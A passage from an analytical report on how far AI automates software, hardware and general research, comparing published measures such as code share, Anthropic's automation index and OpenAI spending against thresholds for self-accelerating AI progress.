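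For this gain to feed back into AI, it would have to lead to a material that chipmakers adopt. Google DeepMind documents only the faster simulations. Marques mentions drugs, catalysts and materials as possible uses, but he doesn't name a new material from the work or a chip that contains one.

In the electricity example, grid operators calculate how much each power station should generate to meet demand at low cost without overloading any lines. Google had trained a neural network to do this quickly, but only 14% of its answers were feasible. After AlphaEvolve improved the network, the figure rose to over 88%, which left far fewer answers to correct.

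A better-run grid could in principle supply more data centres and let companies operate more chips. That would increase the number of chips available for AI work but not their quality, much like the loop through output in the model economy. Google DeepMind does not report that a grid carried more power or that a data centre used it. The gain also comes from operating existing power systems better, so it does not show that research on new energy technology has become faster.

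The gains vary widely. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest AI models, while Google used it to cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google's engineers had probably already found most of the easy improvements to Gemini. If this is typical, AI research tools may at first help most in companies and fields where experts have spent less time on optimisation, and less in frontier laboratories, where the gains would feed back into AI most directly.

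### How long the hardware loop takes

Google could introduce its improved scheduling rule across its data centres without building anything, whereas a better circuit can't be used until the chip is finished. The table lists the reported durations of different parts of the two loops.

| Step | Reported duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tune Gemini's training code with AlphaEvolve | days | Novikov and colleagues |
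| Feed gains back into the next AlphaEvolve | months | Novikov and colleagues |
| Train a leading AI model | three months or more | Chan and colleagues |
| Design a new chip | six months to two years | Goldie, in Infobae |
| Manufacture chips and build facilities | years | Chan and colleagues |

Software also faces delays, because an algorithm that improves training shows its full effect only when a new model is ready. Chan and colleagues mention that companies can reduce this delay by continuing to improve an existing model after its main training run, and that more efficient training can shorten the next run.

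To see what a delay does to a loop, suppose that AI quality rises by 1%. Through software research, this eventually adds a further a percent, and through hardware research a further b percent. These are the sectors' contributions to the sum in Corollary 1, r × f × σ. Now suppose that the software part arrives after T_S years and the hardware part after T_H years. If the gains settle into growth at a constant rate g, then

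a × e^(−g × T_S) + b × e^(−g × T_H) = 1

The exponential terms appear because today's gains come from earlier ones, which were smaller. When g is zero, both terms equal 1 and the left side is a + b. A higher g makes the left side smaller. The equation therefore has a solution with growing gains only if a + b is greater than 1, whatever the delays are, although the delays do change g.

The next table shows how long the gains take to double in two illustrative cases where software's delay is three months. The first case uses the values from the earlier pooling example, and neither sector could pass the threshold alone. In the second case, software could pass it alone.

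| Hardware delay | Software 0.5, hardware 0.6 | Software 1.2, hardware 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 years | 6 months |
| 1 year | 4.7 years | 8 months |
| 3 years | 12 years | 10 months |
| 5 years | 20 years | 11 months |

In the first case, a longer hardware delay slows the loop almost in proportion. In the second, it matters much less, and even with no feedback from hardware at all, the gains would double in just over 11 months. (As Ord argues, fixed delays like these rule out a singularity.)

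Forethought puts the probability that AI progress would accelerate at roughly 65% through chip technology alone, about 50% through software alone, and about 75% through the two together. These rough judgements assume that AI has taken over the human work in each loop, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. They concern whether progress would accelerate, not how many years it would take, so the chip loop could be more likely to accelerate than the software loop and still be slower.

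Forethought also describes a third loop, in which AI and robots build more chips. It gives this loop about an 80% chance of accelerating, the highest of the three, because twice as many robots could build twice as many factories. But this loop also requires the most physical work, since robots first have to be able to build and run chip factories without people.

AI could shorten the hardware delay by speeding up design, but design is only part of the delay. Suppose design takes one year, and manufacturing and installation take another two. If Ricursive reduced design to a week, the delay would fall from three years to about two. In the first case in the table, this would cut the doubling time from 12 years to about eight and a half. Shortening the delay further would require faster manufacturing and installation.

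Rapid growth in the supply of chips helps with the last stage, installation. Cunningham and colleagues report that the supply grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, if all the new chips use a better design, about 70% of the chips in use will have that design after a year. If the supply grew by only 10% a year and nobody replaced old chips, the share would be 9%.

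## How far research is automated in each sector

In the model economy, growth becomes explosive when AI does 13% of the work in every sector, or 20% of hardware research alone. AI wrote over 80% of the approved code at Anthropic in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, according to company figures quoted by Chan and colleagues. The share of code is a different measure from the automation share, f, as are most other published figures. Almost all of these figures also describe software research, while the model's threshold depends most on hardware.

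### What the different measures count

Suppose a project takes 100 hours: 30 for writing code, 20 for planning experiments and 50 for choosing the question, interpreting results and deciding what to do next. AI then writes 80% of the code, which saves 24 hours, but people spend 10 hours reviewing it, so the net time saved is 14%. Suppose AI could also plan the experiments, but the researchers prefer to do this themselves. The share of tasks AI can do, weighted by hours, is then 50%. AI does not lead the project, because people direct the work from start to finish.

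The share of code is the least informative of these figures. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Reviewing the code also takes time, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

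Time saved depends on both how many tasks the AI does and how productive it is, so time saved can rise while f stays the same.

The best measure of f remains the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI researchers. A list of tasks weighted by importance comes fairly close. In its January 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic calculated how much of each occupation Claude can perform, weighting tasks by their importance and by Claude's success rate. But this measures what Claude could do, and employers may use it for less.

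Such a calculation also requires a suitable list of tasks. O*NET, the standard American database of occupations, describes one task of computer scientists as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI found such descriptions far too broad for tracking the automation of AI research, so it drew up its own list.

### Software research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which rates its research and development work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic calls this AI leading the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of the work had reached AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More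 than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

Converting these levels into a value of f requires an assumption about how much of the work AI does at each level. If AI does 90% of the work at AL4 and half of it at AL3, the total is about 55%. If it does only 30% at AL3, the total is about 43%, and counting AL4 alone gives 23%. The index can also rise quickly without a similar rise in AI's contribution, because many tasks may move from just below the AL4 threshold to just above it at about the same time.

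Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. The models may overrate AI's part in the work, and written records may miss the conversations in which people decide what to do. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor its key measurements.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time worked by human staff.

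Agents therefore account for about 76% of the combined working time, but an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

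The company also reports that researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025. It notes that its computing power had grown significantly over the same period, so agents may be only part of the reason.

OpenAI's spending figures are more useful for estimating f. The median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest-using 10% use more than $7,000 each. The average must then be at least $940, because the top 10% contribute at least $700 to it and the next 40% at least $240. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher costs $2,000 a day and salaries make up a third of research spending other than AI. That non-AI spending is then $6,000 per researcher per day, and AI's share of the total is 940/6,940, or about 14%. The true share could be higher, since $940 is a minimum, or lower, since running the models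 probably costs OpenAI less than it charges customers.

| Measure of software research | Value | Main difference from f |
|---|---|---|
| Work at AL3 or above, Anthropic | over 90% | people still do much of this work |
| Approved code written by AI, Anthropic | over 80% | leaves out everything except code |
| Agents' share of working time, OpenAI | 76% | counts all hours as equally valuable |
| Work at AL4, Anthropic | 26% | leaves out AI's part in other work |
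| AI's share of spending, OpenAI (illustration) | 14% | uses invented salary costs |

These figures come from two companies at roughly the same time, so most of the variation probably comes from differences in what they count rather than in how much AI does.

### What surveys and trials add

Cunningham and colleagues list two surveys from 2026 that asked workers how much more productive AI made them. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research institute that measures AI capabilities, estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.

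People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial, METR's Joel Becker and colleagues asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the effect of current ones. Developers may still misjudge that effect, however.

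METR (2026) made a similar criticism of a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, concluding that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also pointed out that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

Anthropic is more cautious about its overall progress than the fourfold figure would imply. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company considers its research significantly faster thanks to AI, but does not believe it is going twice as fast.

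Both statements could be true. If human work makes up a third of research effort and computing power for experiments makes up the rest, making people four times as productive multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* similarly notes that AI can be as useful as having all employees work five times faster without making research itself five times faster.

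Estimates differ on how much faster people would have to work to double the speed of research. Anthropic estimated that its staff would need an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about fivefold. In a Cobb-Douglas model, these estimates imply that labour has an exponent in research progress of 0.19 and 0.43 respectively. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a shortage of computing power holds researchers back.

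### Is software research near a self-sustaining acceleration?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to estimate f by asking how much research productivity rises with each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their threshold of 15% per point, compared with an estimated actual effect of 9%, comes from the condition

returns to research × effect of capabilities on research × effect of algorithms on capabilities > 1

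With returns to research at 1 and each 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adding 6.5 index points, each point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The 9% figure comes from spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported evenly over 16 index points, since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. It assumes that AI brought no benefit at the start of that period, when studies had not clearly shown any. If AI had initially slowed researchers as much as it slowed the developers in Becker's trial, the figure would rise only to about 10% per point.

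The fourfold figure matters more, because it measures people's productivity, while the 15% threshold applies to research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on research tends to be smaller than the effect on people's productivity. With labour at a third of research effort, the 1.6-fold increase calculated above is only 3% per point. But the gains may have come mostly from recent models. If the whole fourfold increase came with the last eight points, people's productivity rose by 19% per point and research productivity by about 6%.

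The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows the threshold for other estimates of this rate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, assuming in each case that research effort triples every year.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Returns to research | Required effect per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest training runs | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
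| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, all stages of training | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| Ho, 2026, all stages of training | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

An effect of 9% per point would already be enough with the highest estimate, but 3% would fall short in every row. Research effort may also have begun to grow faster than threefold a year as companies run more AI researchers, which would lower the returns to research and raise the threshold again.

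Cunningham and colleagues suggest another method, which again uses AI's share of research spending. Companies can get more AI labour either by using a better model or by running more copies of the one they have. Older research on this trade-off implies that one index point is worth roughly 15 to 30% more computing power for running AI. Multiplying this figure by AI's share of research spending gives the effect on research productivity. At a share of 14%, as in the OpenAI illustration, each point would raise productivity by about 2 to 4%. For each point to raise it by 15%, AI would have to account for at least half of all research spending, and at the lower end of the 15 to 30% range even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

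This agrees with the 3% calculated from the staff survey, but both results depend on rough assumptions about spending. The estimate of the trade-off also combines two studies that used different tasks and models, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it out of date.

Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR that the calibration is "very loose and meant to be a first draft", and that the most uncertain part is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress. Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite the same calibration, so their estimate is not independent.

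### Hardware research

It is unclear how much of hardware research is already automated. Davidson and colleagues assume 5% in their simulations but don't claim to have measured it. Cunningham and colleagues use data from AI companies and leave hardware for future work. Cases such as AlphaEvolve show how much AI can speed up one task in chip design, but not what share of hardware research such tasks make up.

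A rough guess at how far a sector's research is automated can start from the kinds of work it involves. Gao and Huang (2026) used language models, calibrated by 31 experts, to break 1,961 work activities from O*NET into 15,817 small actions. They grouped the activities and scored their potential for automation from 0 to 1. Planning and design averaged 0.499, while physical work with tools averaged 0.054.

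Chip research includes both planning and design work and physical work. If planning and design made up 10% of it, the average score would be about 0.10. If they made up a third, it would be 0.20, and if they made up half, 0.28. Using these scores as values of f is questionable, because they are modelled estimates for the economy in general, not observations of chip companies. But they show how much f could depend on the mix of work. With returns to research of 5, an f of 0.10 would contribute 0.5 to the total in the threshold formula, and an f of 0.28 would contribute 1.4, enough for explosive growth without any other sector.

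Equipment makes f harder to estimate from the number of tasks. Forethought considered the possibility that human thinking accounts for only 60% of the inputs to chip research. In that case, if AI did half of the thinking, f would be 0.3, not 0.5.

### General research

General research covers too many fields for a single survey to measure how much of it is automated. In the social sciences, Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 researchers in February and March. It found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, which write and run analysis code on their own. These percentages measure how many researchers use the tools, not how much of their work the tools do. If the adopters gave a quarter of their work to agents, for example, agents would be doing 5% of the total.

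Laboratory work seems harder to automate. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a laboratory. Some could use language models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better in cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

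The trial can't provide a value of f for biology, because it tested whether beginners could do the work at all rather than whether AI speeds up professional biologists, and because newer models might have helped more. It shows that good advice from an AI may not be enough when someone still has to carry out the procedure by hand.

AI's scores on scientific tests are rising quickly. According to R&D World, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 solved 52.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that few AI discoveries have been confirmed by experiment.

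An error in the automation share matters less in general research than in hardware. If the true share were 20% instead of 5%, the total in the threshold formula would rise by 0.08, whereas the same error in hardware would raise it by 0.75.

### Why the figures don't fit the threshold formula

Using the published figures in the formula anyway can give a total below or above the threshold of 1, depending on which figures are chosen. If f is 26% in software and 5% in the other sectors, the total is 0.59. Replacing 26% with the 80% share of code raises it to 1.13. Keeping software at 26% and raising hardware from 5% to 15% gives 1.09.

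The automation share, f, must also use the same definition of research effort as the estimate of returns to research that multiplies it. If that estimate counts computing power for experiments, f must be AI's share of all research effort, including experiments. Suppose AI does 26% of the work that people would otherwise do, and such work makes up a third of research effort. Then f is only about 9%. If tasks are complements, even a correct value of f would apply only for a while.

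The most useful missing data is the split of companies' research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both call for this data. Anthropic already separates some of this spending. During one week in July, safety work received 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven research, compared with 6% for AI research and development as a whole, Mint reports. Combining the size of the AI-driven part with the company's salary costs and other research spending would give a direct estimate of f.

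Researchers would also need to know how the effect of AI changes from one model to the next. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see randomised trials that give some staff a more capable model than others. They also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Surveying managers would be cheaper than running the experiments with different computing budgets that Ho and Whitfill propose.

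For hardware, chip companies would have to report the same division of spending, with equipment and manufacturing tests listed separately. Measuring how much sooner chips are finished with AI's help would show whether faster design tasks speed up the whole project. Without such data, the hardware share in the model remains an assumption.
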